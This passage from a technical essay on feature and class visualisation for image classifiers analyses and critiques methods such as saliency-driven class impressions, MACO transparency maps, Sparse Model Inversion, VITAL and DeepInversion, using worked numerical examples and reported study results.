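Suppose the classifier scores tench as $3f + 2w$ and shark as $f + 2w$, where $f$ and $w$ are the amounts of fin and water, and each feature is a single pixel. The gradient of the tench score is 3 for fin and 2 for water at every step, so the map settles at a ratio of 3:2 on either reading. Plain ascent makes fin and water grow in that same ratio. The rule multiplies each feature's step by its value in the map, which changes the ratio to 9:4. More generally, the rule squares the ratio between gradients when they stay constant from step to step.

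Squaring helps in this case, because it reduces water's share of the growth from 40% to 31%. If water instead has a weight of 4 in both scores, the scores become $3f + 4w$ and $f + 4w$. The margin is still $2f$, so water still doesn't help separate the two classes. But plain ascent now makes fin and water grow in the ratio 3:4, and the rule changes this to 9:16, which raises water's share from 57% to 64%.

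The rule therefore favours strong features over weak ones, regardless of which are discriminative and which are shared. Addepalli and colleagues treat background as a typical weak feature. Their method should suppress the background where it is weak and amplify it where it has the larger gradient.

Something similar may happen in real networks. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the score for "fishing reel" in 2016, they started some runs from pictures of a fish on grass. The pixel updates added more fish but no reels. A learning-rate map built from the same gradients would probably have made the fish appear faster.

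Faster growth does not by itself change where the ascent ends. If no small change to an image can raise the objective, that is true for any positive learning rates. Suppose the fin and the water can each grow to at most 36, with the fin growing by 9 per step and the water by 4. After four steps, the fin has reached its limit and the water is at 16. After nine steps, the water has also reached 36.

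Smoothing can make the head start permanent. Addepalli and colleagues apply the total variation step, which does the smoothing, separately from the uphill step. If the saliency map does not scale the smoothing step too, a feature survives only when the uphill step adds more to it than smoothing removes. The table below shows 100 units of growth per step split between fin and water, with smoothing removing 38 from each, a figure chosen for illustration.

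| Weight of water in both scores | Update | Growth of fin | Growth of water | Fin after smoothing | Water after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Plain ascent | 60 | 40 | +22 | +2 |
| 2 | With the map | 69 | 31 | +31 | −7 |
| 4 | Plain ascent | 43 | 57 | +5 | +19 |
| 4 | With the map | 36 | 64 | −2 | +26 |

The map removes water that plain ascent would have kept if water is the weaker feature. But if water is the stronger one, the map removes the fin, which is the only feature that separates the two classes, and the result is a picture of water.

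A map built from the gradient of the margin would avoid this error. That gradient is 2 for fin and 0 for water, no matter how heavily water weighs in both scores, so only the fin would grow. Maximising the margin directly would also add pondweed if it lowered the shark score by 4 and left the tench score unchanged, because its margin gradient would be 4. With the map, the ascent still follows the tench score, whose gradient for pondweed is 0. Multiplying the two gradients gives 0, so no pondweed would appear.

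The margin map should keep only pixels whose margin and tench-score gradients have the same sign. Suppose mud adds 1 to the tench score and 5 to the shark score, giving it a margin gradient of −4. If the map used absolute values without this restriction, the mud would grow at a rate of 4, compared with 6 for the fin, even though mud makes the classifier less likely to choose tench.

This proposal is an inference from the algebra, and Addepalli and colleagues did not test it. It would need a second backward pass at each step. With a thousand classes, the strongest rival class may change from one step to the next, and the map would change with it. Weighting the rival classes by their softmax probabilities would make those changes less abrupt.

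### Growing a single object

The learning-rate map alone does not guarantee one object, because the important pixels may lie in several separate places. The second run is meant to connect them. Let $\mathrm{circ}(x, y, r)$ be a mask that is 1 inside a circle of radius $r$ around the point $(x, y)$ and 0 outside it. Addepalli and colleagues choose the centre

$$(x, y)_{\max} = \arg\max_{(x,y)} \sum_{i,j} \left| M \odot \mathrm{circ}(x, y, r) \right|,$$

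where $M$ is the map from the last iteration of the first run. They do not state the radius for this search, although it affects the result. A very small circle will land on a single sensitive detail such as an eye, while a larger one will prefer an area with many sensitive pixels, such as a whole head.

In the second run, the radius grows by about one pixel per iteration. At a radius of 50, a circle that lies wholly inside the image covers about 16% of it. At the final radius of 150, a circle in the middle of the image covers more than 99%. So for an object near the centre, the mask controls the order in which the picture grows but not its final extent. The mask does limit the extent for objects elsewhere, because the final circle covers about 60% of the image if its centre lies halfway along an edge and 35% if it lies in a corner.

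At first, only pixels near the chosen spot are updated to raise the class score, and Addepalli and colleagues rely on total variation to make the area around the object fade. As the circle widens, the easiest way to raise the score may be to extend what is already there, for example by adding a body to a head. Once the circle covers the image, the mask no longer prevents a second head. Whether one appears depends on how long the run continues and how heavily the map still weights the first object. Addepalli and colleagues do not say how long the second run is, or whether it starts from the draft or from new noise.

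Nguyen and colleagues had also used the order of growth to get a single object with their 2016 centre-biased regularisation, which sharpens one blurred object in the middle of the picture. Their schedule has five phases, and the first three run for 150 iterations each. Smoothing weakens from phase to phase, and the learning rate falls from 11 to 6 to 1, which helps to keep the object from the first phase. The canvas grows from 227 to 272 to 327 pixels on each side. The network receives only a 227-pixel patch at a time, and the patches stay close to the centre.

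The last two phases sharpen the image. The fourth runs for 30 iterations on the centre only. The fifth runs for 10 iterations and lets the patches move anywhere, to even out the difference in sharpness between the centre and the rest of the image. In both phases, Nguyen and colleagues crop the gradient to its central 127 by 127 pixels, or 31% of the patch.

The two methods differ mainly in how they choose the location. Nguyen and colleagues fix it in advance, while Addepalli and colleagues take it from the network's gradients, so an important feature near the edge can become the starting point. This choice depends on the quality of the map, so if the largest gradients in the draft fall on water, the second run will start from water.

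Using centre-biased regularisation alone, Nguyen and colleagues got a single can without a setting for the class "milk can". When they started from an average of 15 photographs of milk cans, which showed a blurred brown surface, they got a can on a table. The classifier helped to turn the surface into a table, but the surface itself came from the photographs. A setting in a class visualisation may therefore come as much from the starting image as from the network. Addepalli and colleagues start from the average training picture, which has the same kind of influence but is much weaker.

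In *Plug-In Inversion*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) later grew images from the centre without any smoothing penalty. They optimised a small patch, enlarged it, surrounded it with new noise and optimised again, in seven stages of 400 iterations. They found that without this restriction, the content can scatter towards the edges, because convolutional networks detect features regardless of position. They also changed the colours randomly during optimisation, and used the same settings for dozens of networks of different designs.

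Unlike Addepalli and colleagues, they also measured the results. They made one image per ImageNet class from a vision transformer and tested how a range of other networks classified them. On average, the other networks assigned 77.0% of the images to the intended class, against 35.2% for images from an older method, DeepDream. For a network built without convolution or attention, the figures were 49.2% and 51.3%, so the advantage depends on the classifying network's design. The comparison covers the whole method, including the colour changes, and does not isolate the effect of growing from the centre. It also measures whether other networks recognise the features, while the network that produced an image may rely on something else.

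### The evidence for saliency-driven images

Addepalli and colleagues support their claims only with pictures. They compare their images with ordinary class impressions for three classes: watch-tower, fox and broom. Each of their images contains one object, while the baseline images contain several, and they judge the quality of their own to be much better. Tamboli's overview shows six examples, three from the same classes and the others of a dog, a spider and a bird. Tamboli expresses surprise that they look like real objects and not like noise.

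Those pictures show that the procedure can produce recognisable single objects from VGG-F, but not how often it succeeds, since Addepalli and colleagues present a handful of the thousand classes and do not explain how they picked them. They report no class scores, confidences or margins, no classification by other networks and no ratings by people. They tried only one classifier, VGG-F, which is an older convolutional design, and visualisations of older designs have the least high-frequency noise.

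The comparison also changes three things at once, because the new images use total-variation smoothing, the learning-rate map and the growing mask, and the baseline uses none of them. Addepalli and colleagues show the effect of total variation separately for the tench, and the effect of the second run with a before-and-after pair of images. They never remove only the learning-rate map. Smoothing and the mask might account for most of the improvement, and they must do so if the map froze after five steps, as the literal formula implies.

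The central claim, that the images contain highly discriminative features, has the least support. Nobody removed a feature from the images, or from photographs, to see whether the classifier's choice changed. A clean picture of a single fox could come from a classifier that relies on the fox's ears, its colour or the snow around it.

A small experiment would fill part of the gap. It would generate images for each of the thousand classes using plain ascent, the map only, the mask only and both, with the same starting noise and smoothing. Comparing the margins would show whether the map increases the share of discriminative features or only the contrast between strong and weak ones. Repeating the comparison with a margin map would test the proposal above.

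### Fused images of two classes

Addepalli and colleagues also use region growing to make "negative images", which combine two or more classes. They grow the first class from a single pixel for a few iterations, then grow the second from a different region for a few more. Their two examples merge a fish with a hen and a bottle with a hen. The parts blend into each other without the visible seam that pasting two photographs together would leave.

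Addepalli and colleagues state that such images belong to neither class confidently, because each contains features of the other. That holds only if the two scores end up close. If fish and hen both score 10 and every other class scores far lower, each gets a confidence of about 50%. If fish scores 12 and hen scores 9 instead, the confidence in fish is 95%. The procedure does not balance the scores, and the paper reports no confidences for the two examples.

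They suggest, but did not test, three uses for the images: training more robust classifiers, making confidences more accurate and teaching a classifier to reject pictures that belong to none of its classes. The nearest precedent is the 2014 work on fooling images, in which adding synthetic patterns as an extra class protected AlexNet, but not LeNet, against newly evolved patterns. Unlike those patterns, fused images contain recognisable parts of real classes, so a classifier trained to reject them might also learn to reject an ordinary photograph of a hen beside a bottle.

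### Letting attention choose the patches

Hu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Model Inversion*, apply a related idea to vision transformers. They stop updating unimportant patches altogether, whereas Addepalli and colleagues only slow the updates to unimportant pixels. Hu and colleagues also have a different purpose, which is to quickly produce synthetic images that can replace unavailable training data.

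Besides the patches of the image, a vision transformer processes one extra element, the class token, which collects information from the patches and passes it to the final classifier. In each layer, attention weights determine how much the class token takes from each patch. Its new activations are a weighted sum,

$$x_{\text{class}} = \sum_j a_j v_j,$$

where $v_j$ holds the information from element $j$ and $a_j$ is its attention weight. Hu and colleagues average the weights over the parallel attention units of the last layer and use them to rank the patches. The network computes these weights anyway, so the ranking is free.

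At iterations 50, 100, 200 and 300 of a 4,000-iteration run, the method discards the 30% of the remaining patches with the lowest attention. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 196 patches of 16 by 16, and fewer than 50 remain after the fourth cut. Hu and colleagues discard the patches in stages because the early image is mostly noise, which makes the important patches hard to identify. But all four cuts fall within the first 8% of the run, and a discarded patch never returns, so any feature that would have developed there later is lost. In Addepalli and colleagues' method, a pixel that changes slowly at first can still change faster later if its gradient grows.

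Hu and colleagues report how much each group of patches lowered the classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the confidence. The patches marked as background lowered the loss from 10.78 to 10.69, leaving confidence at about 0.002%. Those marked as foreground lowered it from 10.78 to 0.12, raising confidence to about 89%. The network therefore needs only a small part of a synthetic image to classify it confidently. This result does not show which parts of a photograph the network relies on, because the low-attention patches in these synthetic images contain mostly leftover noise, while the same positions in a photograph would contain real scenery.

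Discarding patches made the procedure 2.6 to 3.8 times as fast. Hu and colleagues also used the images to teach one network what another had learned, by training the student's final layer to match the teacher's outputs. The table gives the student's accuracy on two standard sets of small photographs, CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

| Network and dataset | Teacher | Student, full images | Student, remaining patches only |
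|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, CIFAR-10 | 90.2% | 69.5% | 90.1% |
| Small transformer, CIFAR-100 | 71.7% | 70.3% | 70.5% |
| Larger transformer, CIFAR-10 | 95.4% | 90.0% | 95.1% |
| Larger transformer, CIFAR-100 | 79.4% | 74.9% | 74.5% |

The remaining patches evidently held most of the class information that the students could use. Still, the students had already learned general visual features from ImageNet, and they could reach the teacher's accuracy while relying on different features. Hu and colleagues compared their method with others that synthesise the whole image, but not with Saliency-driven Class Impressions.

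Attention weights have the same limitation as the class-score gradient in the fin-and-water example. They measure how much information the class token takes from a patch, not whether that information favours one class over another. A patch of water could get a high weight and raise the scores of tench and shark equally.

Hu and colleagues also want to keep misleading context out of their images, such as the ocean behind a waterbird, because a student network might otherwise learn to rely on it. But someone inspecting a classifier needs the class visualisation to include the ocean if the network relies on it to recognise waterbirds. The attention ranking might well preserve the ocean in that case, since the network has to get information about it from some of the patches. The remaining patches would then include what most people call background, although Hu and colleagues would call them foreground.

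## Making unimportant regions transparent

A class visualisation fills its whole frame, so a viewer cannot tell which parts matter to the class score. A transparency map gives each pixel an opacity between 0 (invisible) and 1 (fully visible), so that the unimportant parts fade. Gradient ascent can learn the opacities together with the colours, which changes the picture itself. Alternatively, a program can add up the gradients that the ascent computes anyway and use the total to fade parts of the finished picture.

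### Learning the opacity

Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) introduced learned opacity in *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*. They give each pixel a fourth number, its opacity $a$, alongside its red, green and blue values. The network accepts only three, so at each step the program lays the image $I$ over a background $B$ and passes the blend $O$ to the network:

$$O = a \odot I + (1 - a) \odot B.$$

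A pixel with an opacity of 0.25 is one quarter its own colour and three quarters background.

A fixed background does not work, because the ascent can use its colour as part of the image. If the background is always black, a transparent pixel raises the score just as much as an opaque black one. The night sky behind a lighthouse could then become transparent even if the network relied on the darkness. Mordvintsev and colleagues point out that this amounts to optimising an ordinary image and cutting out whatever matches the background, so they use a new random background at every step. A transparent pixel then has a different colour each time, so it can stay transparent without lowering the score much only if the score hardly depends on its content.

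The researchers tried real images and several types of noise as random backgrounds, found no meaningful difference, and chose smooth Gaussian noise for simplicity. They also tried backgrounds optimised to work against the image, which did no better on average and seemed to make some areas near the object opaque. They compared the backgrounds by eye on only three neurons, so they may have missed small differences.

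Without a further change, every pixel would become opaque, because that gives the ascent full control over what the network receives. Mordvintsev and colleagues therefore multiply the objective by the average transparency. For a class score, this gives

$$J = S_c(O) \, (1 - \bar a),$$

where $\bar a$ is the mean opacity. An image with a score of 10 and a mean opacity of 0.8 gets $10 \times 0.2 = 2$. An image with a score of 7 and a mean opacity of 0.3 gets $7 \times 0.7 = 4.9$, so the sparser image wins despite its lower score.

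As the image fills up, extra opacity also has to add more to the score to be worthwhile. Making another 1% of the frame opaque has to add more than 0.10 in the sparser image and more than 0.53 in the fuller one. This should discourage repeated objects. If one lemur covers 20% of the frame and scores 10, the objective is 8. If a second lemur raises the coverage to 40% and the score to 13, the objective falls to 7.8.

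### What the opacity measures

A region that stays opaque adds enough to the class score to justify its area, but it may not help distinguish the class from other classes. The earlier fish classifier, for example, scores tench as $3f + 2w$ and shark as $f + 2w$, for fin $f$ and water $w$. Suppose one unit of either feature covers 20% of the frame and the random background adds nothing to either score on average.

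| Opaque regions | Tench score | Margin over shark | Score × transparency | Margin × transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin only | 3 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Water only | 2 | 0 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Fin and water | 5 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

With the class score as the objective, the best image keeps the water. With the margin, the best image shows only the fin.

However, the product favours more opaque images when the number it multiplies is negative, as the margin often is in an image of noise. With a margin of −2, the product rises from −1.4 at a mean opacity of 0.3 to −0.4 at 0.8. Class scores have a related problem. Subtracting 6 from all of them changes no prediction, but the two images that scored 10 and 7 now score 4 and 1. Their products are then 0.8 and 0.7, so the more opaque image has the higher value. Mordvintsev and colleagues developed the product for activations inside a network, not for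 class scores.

Subtracting a penalty avoids both problems. With the objective $S_c(O) - \beta \bar a$, adding a constant to every class score no longer changes which image scores highest, but someone has to choose $\beta$. In the original comparison of 10 with 7, the sparser image scores higher only if $\beta$ is above 6. If the margin replaces the class score in the fish example, any $\beta$ between 0 and 10 keeps the fin and removes the water.

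Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) used a penalty of this kind in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* to learn masks for real photographs. Their objective also lowers the network's confidence in the class when the network receives only the hidden part, so the mask cannot leave out half of the evidence. But they blend each photograph with a fixed background, a blurred copy of itself. Calm blue water looks much the same after blurring, so a mask could hide it with little effect on the network's output, even if the network relied on its colour.

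### Accumulating gradients in MACO

MACO, short for magnitude constrained optimisation, produces a transparency map without learning any opacities. Fel and colleagues developed it to get clear images from newer networks. It builds on the Fourier parameterisation. Each of the waves that make up the image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes at their average over a set of photographs, such as ImageNet, and optimises only the phases:

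$$I = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\!\left(r e^{i\varphi}\right), \qquad \varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ S_c(\tau(I)) \right].$$

Here $r$ holds the magnitudes, $\varphi$ holds the phases, $\tau$ is a random transformation, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns waves back into pixels. Because the magnitudes are fixed, fine detail cannot become stronger than it is in an average photograph. The choice of phase follows experiments in which people recognised objects mainly by phase.

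As a side effect, fixing the magnitudes is likely to leave some texture in areas that do not matter to the class, which makes a transparency map more useful. By Parseval's theorem, the magnitudes alone determine the sum of the squared pixel values. Before any adjustment to the valid pixel range, the ascent can therefore move contrast around the image but cannot remove it.

Each of the 256 steps works as follows:

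1. Convert the fixed magnitudes and the current phases into pixels.
2. Take random crops, covering 25% of the image on average, and add noise of up to 0.1.
3. Compute the class score and backpropagate to the pixels.
4. Add the size of each pixel's gradient to a running total.
5. Continue the backpropagation from the pixels to the phases, and update the phases.

After the last step, dividing the totals by the number of steps $N$ gives the map:

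$$\alpha = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_n} \right|,$$

where $I_n$ is the image at step $n$. Only step 4 is extra, and it costs one addition per pixel value. The pixel gradient is already available because the chain rule needs it to reach the phases:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial \varphi} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I} \, \frac{\partial I}{\partial \varphi}.$$

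The absolute value comes from DEEL's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)*, the documentation for a TensorFlow version of the method. It defines the map as a sum instead of an average, but the two differ only by a constant factor.

Fel and colleagues compare the averaging to SmoothGrad (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017), which adds random noise to one image several times, computes a saliency map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the averaging cancels random variation in the gradients and leaves the main signal. MACO instead averages over steps that run from an undeveloped image to a finished one, so its map shows where the score was sensitive during the whole ascent. An area that mattered only early in the ascent can remain visible. Running SmoothGrad on the finished image would avoid this, but it would require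 one more backward pass for each noisy copy.

The random crops may also distort the map. Suppose each crop is half as wide and half as high as the image and is equally likely to land anywhere inside it. Every crop then includes the centre, but only a quarter include a pixel halfway between the centre and a corner. The centre would collect four times as much gradient even if the network responded equally to both places. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of crops that included it would correct for this. Fel and colleagues do not discuss the problem.

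A transparency map can be made without fixing the magnitudes. Horama, a PyTorch library that contains the official MACO code, returns one for ordinary Fourier visualisations. A later method called VITAL also uses a transparency map.

MACO's map changes only how the image is displayed, because the ascent never uses it. The network scored the finished shark image with the surrounding water at full strength, even if the map later hides that water. Addepalli and colleagues' learning-rate map, by contrast, affects the ascent. With learned opacity, the network receives random content in place of the transparent areas throughout the ascent, so the visible features have to produce the score without those areas.

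### Removing the parts of MACO

Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one after another on FlexiViT, a vision transformer that can work with patches of different sizes. They measured the class score and two distances from real photographs, both computed from a network's activations. FID compares the whole set of generated images with a set of photographs, while the plausibility score measures how far each generated image is from real ones. Lower is better for both distances.

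Removing the transparency map changed the class score from 5.12 to 5.05 and FID from 211.0 to 208.1. The plausibility score worsened by 8%, from 572 to 618. Removing the crops and noise as well raised the class score to 11.7 but made plausibility worse still, presumably because the ascent could then use fragile noise patterns.

Since the map is not used in the ascent, the first set of differences presumably comes from measuring the faded pictures instead of the full ones. If so, fading the areas with small gradients barely changed the class score, which is mild evidence that the map correctly marks them as unimportant. A stronger test would compare this with the effect of fading random areas of the same size, and measure the margin too.

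Fel and colleagues tested MACO as a whole by giving images made from FlexiViT to six other classifiers. On average, these assigned 81% of the MACO images to the intended class, compared with 40% for the older Fourier method. But Fel and colleagues acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well. A visualisation may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images to reveal a spurious feature, which MACO does not allow.

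### Whether transparency helps people predict the network

A transparency map is meant to help viewers, so experiments with people are a natural way to judge it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) devised a suitable task in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* Participants saw nine reference images for one channel (a grid of activations) inside a network. They were then shown two copies of a photograph, each with a square covering a different part, and were asked which copy would activate the channel more. In one copy, the square was placed where it lowered the activation most, and in the other, where it left the activation highest.

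The 323 crowdworkers in the experiment chose correctly about 68% of the time with feature visualisations, 60% with no reference images and 66% to 67% with other references, such as photographs that strongly activate the channel. Guessing would give 50%, and always choosing the copy that left the main object more visible would give 63%. One set of references was photographs blurred everywhere except around the most important patch, much as a transparency map would fade unimportant regions. These helped no more than unaltered photographs.

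Fel and colleagues adapted the task to class scores. They recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 174, after excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance. Each person saw either visualisations from one method (MACO with the map, MACO without the map or the older Fourier method) or no visualisations. Everyone answered 57 questions, one for each combination of 19 classes and three networks.

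For the main study, the researchers also moved the less harmful square so that it covered another object or a different part of the same object. In a pilot study, that square had often covered only background, so people who saw no visualisations were right 83% of the time.

Seeing MACO visualisations multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 2.0 with the map and by 2.5 without it, compared with seeing no visualisations. Someone who would otherwise be right 60% of the time would be right 75% of the time with the map and 79% without it. Both versions also beat the older Fourier method, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

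This null result makes a large benefit from the map unlikely in this task. On the study's logarithmic scale, the map's estimated effect is −0.23. If its standard error is 0.13, like those of the reported comparisons, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.48 to +0.02, which is compatible with no effect or moderate harm.

The map could still be accurate. People may look at a shark in murky water anyway, and if so, they learn nothing new when the water is faded. The map also had little opportunity to help in this task because the researchers moved the second square off the background. Participants therefore seldom had to choose between an object and its surroundings, which is when hiding irrelevant scenery would be most useful. The right answer also depended on the class score, not the margin, so the study did not test whether the visible features were discriminative.

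Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that saliency maps of photographs helped users find biases in simple cases but did little to help them understand networks in complex cases.

### Choosing a threshold, smoothing and display

A threshold turns gradual opacities into a clear outline, but no single value suits every kind of map. Du and colleagues set it at a multiple of each map's mean. For drawing boxes around objects in photographs, the best multiple was 5 for plain gradient maps, whose high values are concentrated in few pixels, but 0.5 for an earlier type of learned mask. These multiples favour covering the whole object, whether or not the classifier uses all of it. For a class visualisation, it makes more sense to raise the threshold until hiding more of the picture behind random backgrounds clearly lowers the margin. Keeping gradual opacities avoids choosing a threshold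 but leaves faint areas for viewers to interpret.

Smoothing should come before the threshold, because raw gradients differ sharply between neighbouring pixels and would leave scattered specks in the mask. Du and colleagues get smooth masks by combining coarse grids of activations, often 14 by 14 cells, and enlarging the result to image size. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, each cell of a 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate a small eye from the surrounding fur. A light blur of MACO's map would preserve more detail.

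The unmasked image should appear beside the masked one, because the network scored the unmasked image and viewers can use it to notice when the map has hidden something relevant, such as the water around a duck. With MACO this takes no extra work, since both DEEL's library and Horama return the image and the map separately. Learned opacity has no such unmasked image, because the colours of fully transparent pixels never reach the network and are left over from the optimisation. Placing the result on two or three different backgrounds shows viewers which areas are transparent without presenting those colours as content.

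## Matching real images and weighting features by relevance

The class visualisations described so far are made by raising a class score or a confidence. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead changes an image until the classifier's internal activations have the same distribution as they do for real photographs of the class, usually 50 of them. The resulting pictures are much easier to recognise than earlier ones, but much of the resemblance may come from the photographs rather than from what the classifier relies on.

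### Sort-matching

For each channel of a layer, VITAL compares the activations in the generated image with those in the photographs. It sorts both sets of values before comparing them, so the fox does not have to be in the same place in every image. This technique comes from *Exact Feature Distribution Matching for Arbitrary Style Transfer and Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022).

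Suppose a channel has three positions, with activations (5, 1, 3) in the generated image and (2, 8, 4) in a photograph:

1. Rank the generated activations. The first is the largest, the second the smallest and the third lies between them.
2. Sort the real activations into 2, 4, 8.
3. Give each position the real value of the same rank, which makes the target (8, 2, 4).
4. Compute the mean squared error, $(3^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)/3 \approx 3.67$.

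The gradient then pushes the 5 towards 8, the 1 towards 2 and the 3 towards 4. With several photographs, VITAL sorts each one's activations and averages the values of equal rank before step 3. The full objective, which the procedure minimises, is

$$\mathcal{L}(I) = \sum_l \frac{1}{n_l} \lVert A_l(I) - \hat A_l \rVert_2^2 + \alpha_1 \mathrm{TV}(I) + \alpha_2 \lVert I \rVert_2,$$

where $A_l(I)$ holds the $n_l$ activations of layer $l$, $\hat A_l$ holds their targets, and the last two terms penalise speckle and large pixel values. For some networks, Görgün and colleagues also weight the layers differently.

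This objective penalises repetition. Suppose a channel responds to fox ears, and its activations are (9, 9, 9, 0) in the generated image and (9, 0, 0, 0) in a photograph. Two of the three nines have a target of zero, so the error is $(81 + 81)/4 = 40.5$. Score ascent has no such term, and the extra ears would raise the score. If the photographs also show the feature three times, the error is zero and the repetition stays.

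Averaging can produce targets that match no photograph. If half the photographs give (9, 0, 0, 0) and half give (9, 9, 9, 0), the target is (9, 4.5, 4.5, 0), which represents one full-strength copy and two at half strength.

Sorting also discards position. An image with activations (0, 0, 9, 0) matches (9, 0, 0, 0) perfectly, and VITAL sorts every channel separately, so matching within one layer does not keep an ear next to an eye. Only deeper layers, where each activation covers a larger part of the image, constrain the arrangement. This loss of position probably explains many of the failures. Görgün and colleagues found unrealistic structure in a Persian cat from ResNet-50 and a husky from the vision transformer ViT-L-32. Complex scenes such as an ambulance or a vacuum cleaner were hard for people to interpret, and the transformer's scorpion and water snake were not clearly visible.

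### DeepInversion and simpler statistics

An earlier method, DeepInversion, matches only the mean and variance of each channel. Yin, Molchanov and colleagues (2019), in *Dreaming to Distill*, developed it to replace training images that are no longer available. It needs no photographs, because many convolutional networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which store a running mean and variance for every channel during training. DeepInversion minimises the classification loss plus the distance between these stored values and those of the generated images:

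$$\mathcal{R}(I) = \sum_l \lVert \mu_l(I) - \bar\mu_l \rVert_2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(I) - \bar\sigma_l^2 \rVert_2.$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ are the means and variances in layer $l$ for a batch of generated images, and the bars mark the stored values. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues trained a student network only on synthetic images from a teacher with 95.4% accuracy. The student's accuracy was 30.0% without the matching term and 91.4% with it.

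Means and variances leave out a lot, though. The activations (4, 1, 1, 0) and (3, 3, 0, 0) both have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 2.25, although the first set has one strong peak and the second has two equal ones. Sort-matching distinguishes them, giving an error of 1.5. Zhang and colleagues argue more generally that real activations are usually too complicated for a bell curve to describe.

The stored values are also computed over all classes together, so a single image of a fox would have to match averages that include lorries and teapots. This may be why DeepInversion works better on batches. Networks without batch normalisation, including most vision transformers, don't store these values.

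### How recognisable the images are

Görgün and colleagues used each method to make three images for each ImageNet class, then classified the images with the network that had produced them. They also tested the images on CLIP, a separate network trained to match pictures with captions. An image counts as recognised if CLIP places it closest to descriptions of the right class, such as "a photo of a fox". The table gives the results for ResNet-50, with the older Fourier method in the last row.

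| Images | Classified as the target class | Recognised by CLIP | FID (lower is closer to photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 69.1% | – |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% | 58.8 |
| DeepInversion, batches of 64 | 100% | 29.9% | 35.8 |
| Plug-In Inversion | 100% | 17.5% | 241.5 |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% | 360.7 |
| Fourier | 21.3% | 6.7% | 422.4 |

CLIP provides the fairest comparison because none of the methods optimises for it. FID favours VITAL and DeepInversion because it compares ResNet-50 activations, which both methods also match. CLIP recognised only 4.7% of the images that DeepInversion produced one at a time.

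CLIP recognised 56% to 68% of the images VITAL generated from four other networks. It recognised 68.2% of those from ViT-L-16, compared with 64.8% of photographs. An image matched to the average of 50 photographs may well be more typical of its class than any one of them.

MACO's low accuracy is surprising, because other classifiers recognised most of its images in the experiments by Fel and colleagues. MACO's use of small random crops may partly explain this, because the network does not receive the whole image until the test. Enlarging the images from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side lowered the accuracy to 2.1%, which fits this explanation.

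VITAL's images also produce confidence levels close to those for real photographs. ResNet-50 gave VITAL's tiger image 86.1% for "tiger" and 13.8% for "tiger cat", compared with 86.3% and 13.6% for photographs of tigers. DeepInversion's tiger image got 99.8% and 0.1%. The margin between the two classes, which is the logarithm of the ratio of their confidences, is about 1.8 for VITAL and the photographs but about 6.6 for DeepInversion.

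VITAL takes roughly 40 seconds to generate a class image, including the time to compute the photographs' activations. MACO takes 23 to 28 seconds and DeepInversion takes one to three minutes. VITAL takes two to three minutes to visualise a neuron inside the network.

People also found VITAL's images easier to understand. In a study with 58 participants, each person did three tasks:

- They rated how well images of ten classes matched the class names, from 1 to 5.
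- They rated how well images of ten inner neurons matched photographs that strongly activate those neurons.
- They described unlabelled class images in their own words.

In both rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many scores of 4 or 5 as the other methods. The second task gives VITAL an advantage, because it scores resemblance to the same kind of photographs that VITAL matches. In the third task, a text encoder measured how close each description was to the true class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than the other methods'.

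A second study, with 42 people, used the task from Zimmermann and colleagues, in which participants predict which of two covered photographs activates the network more. For class outputs, participants were right 100% of the time with VITAL or DeepInversion, 92.9% with MACO and 90.5% with the Fourier method. These percentages correspond to 42 answers per method, so VITAL and MACO differ by only three answers, which could easily be chance. Görgün and colleagues give no result for people who saw no visualisation, but such people did well in the pilot study by Fel and colleagues, so the task may have been easy.

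### What the photographs contribute

VITAL's standard objective for class images does not include a class score. In ResNet-50, it covers five blocks of layers, all before the final classification layer. If the class score is written as $S_c = W_c^\top f(I) + b_c$, the objective depends on the activations that lead up to $f(I)$ but not on the class weights $W_c$. The class affects the objective only through the choice of photographs. If someone changed $W_c$ so that the tench score ignored water, VITAL would still produce the same image of a tench.

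This independence protects VITAL from Srinivas and Fleuret's trick of adding the same function to every class score, which can fill a score-based visualisation with arbitrary content. But VITAL is also unaffected by differences in the final layer that do change predictions. For example, Gustav and colleagues built their pathology classifier by keeping an existing network frozen and training only a new final layer, so standard VITAL would use nothing that the training had changed.

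Early layers add to the problem because they preserve features that later layers may ignore. Görgün and colleagues found that matching early blocks transfers colours and textures, while matching deeper blocks adds shapes and structure. If a classifier's later layers ignored colour, its visualisation of a fox would therefore still have realistic colours.

The drake in Singla and Feizi's experiments shows how this could mislead. The network relied far more on the water than on the duck's head. Photographs of drakes nearly always show the head, though, and a network that distinguishes many kinds of bird probably has channels that respond to heads. VITAL would then draw a good head whether or not the network needs it to identify a drake.

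Görgün and colleagues tested the effect of contaminated references by adding 5, 10 or 20 photographs from other classes to the reference set. CLIP's recognition rate for the resulting images fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, but ResNet-50 still assigned at least 99.8% of them to the target class. The classifier and the class were the same in every run, so the photographs caused the change in appearance. The classification rate can therefore stay high even when the appearance of the images changes.

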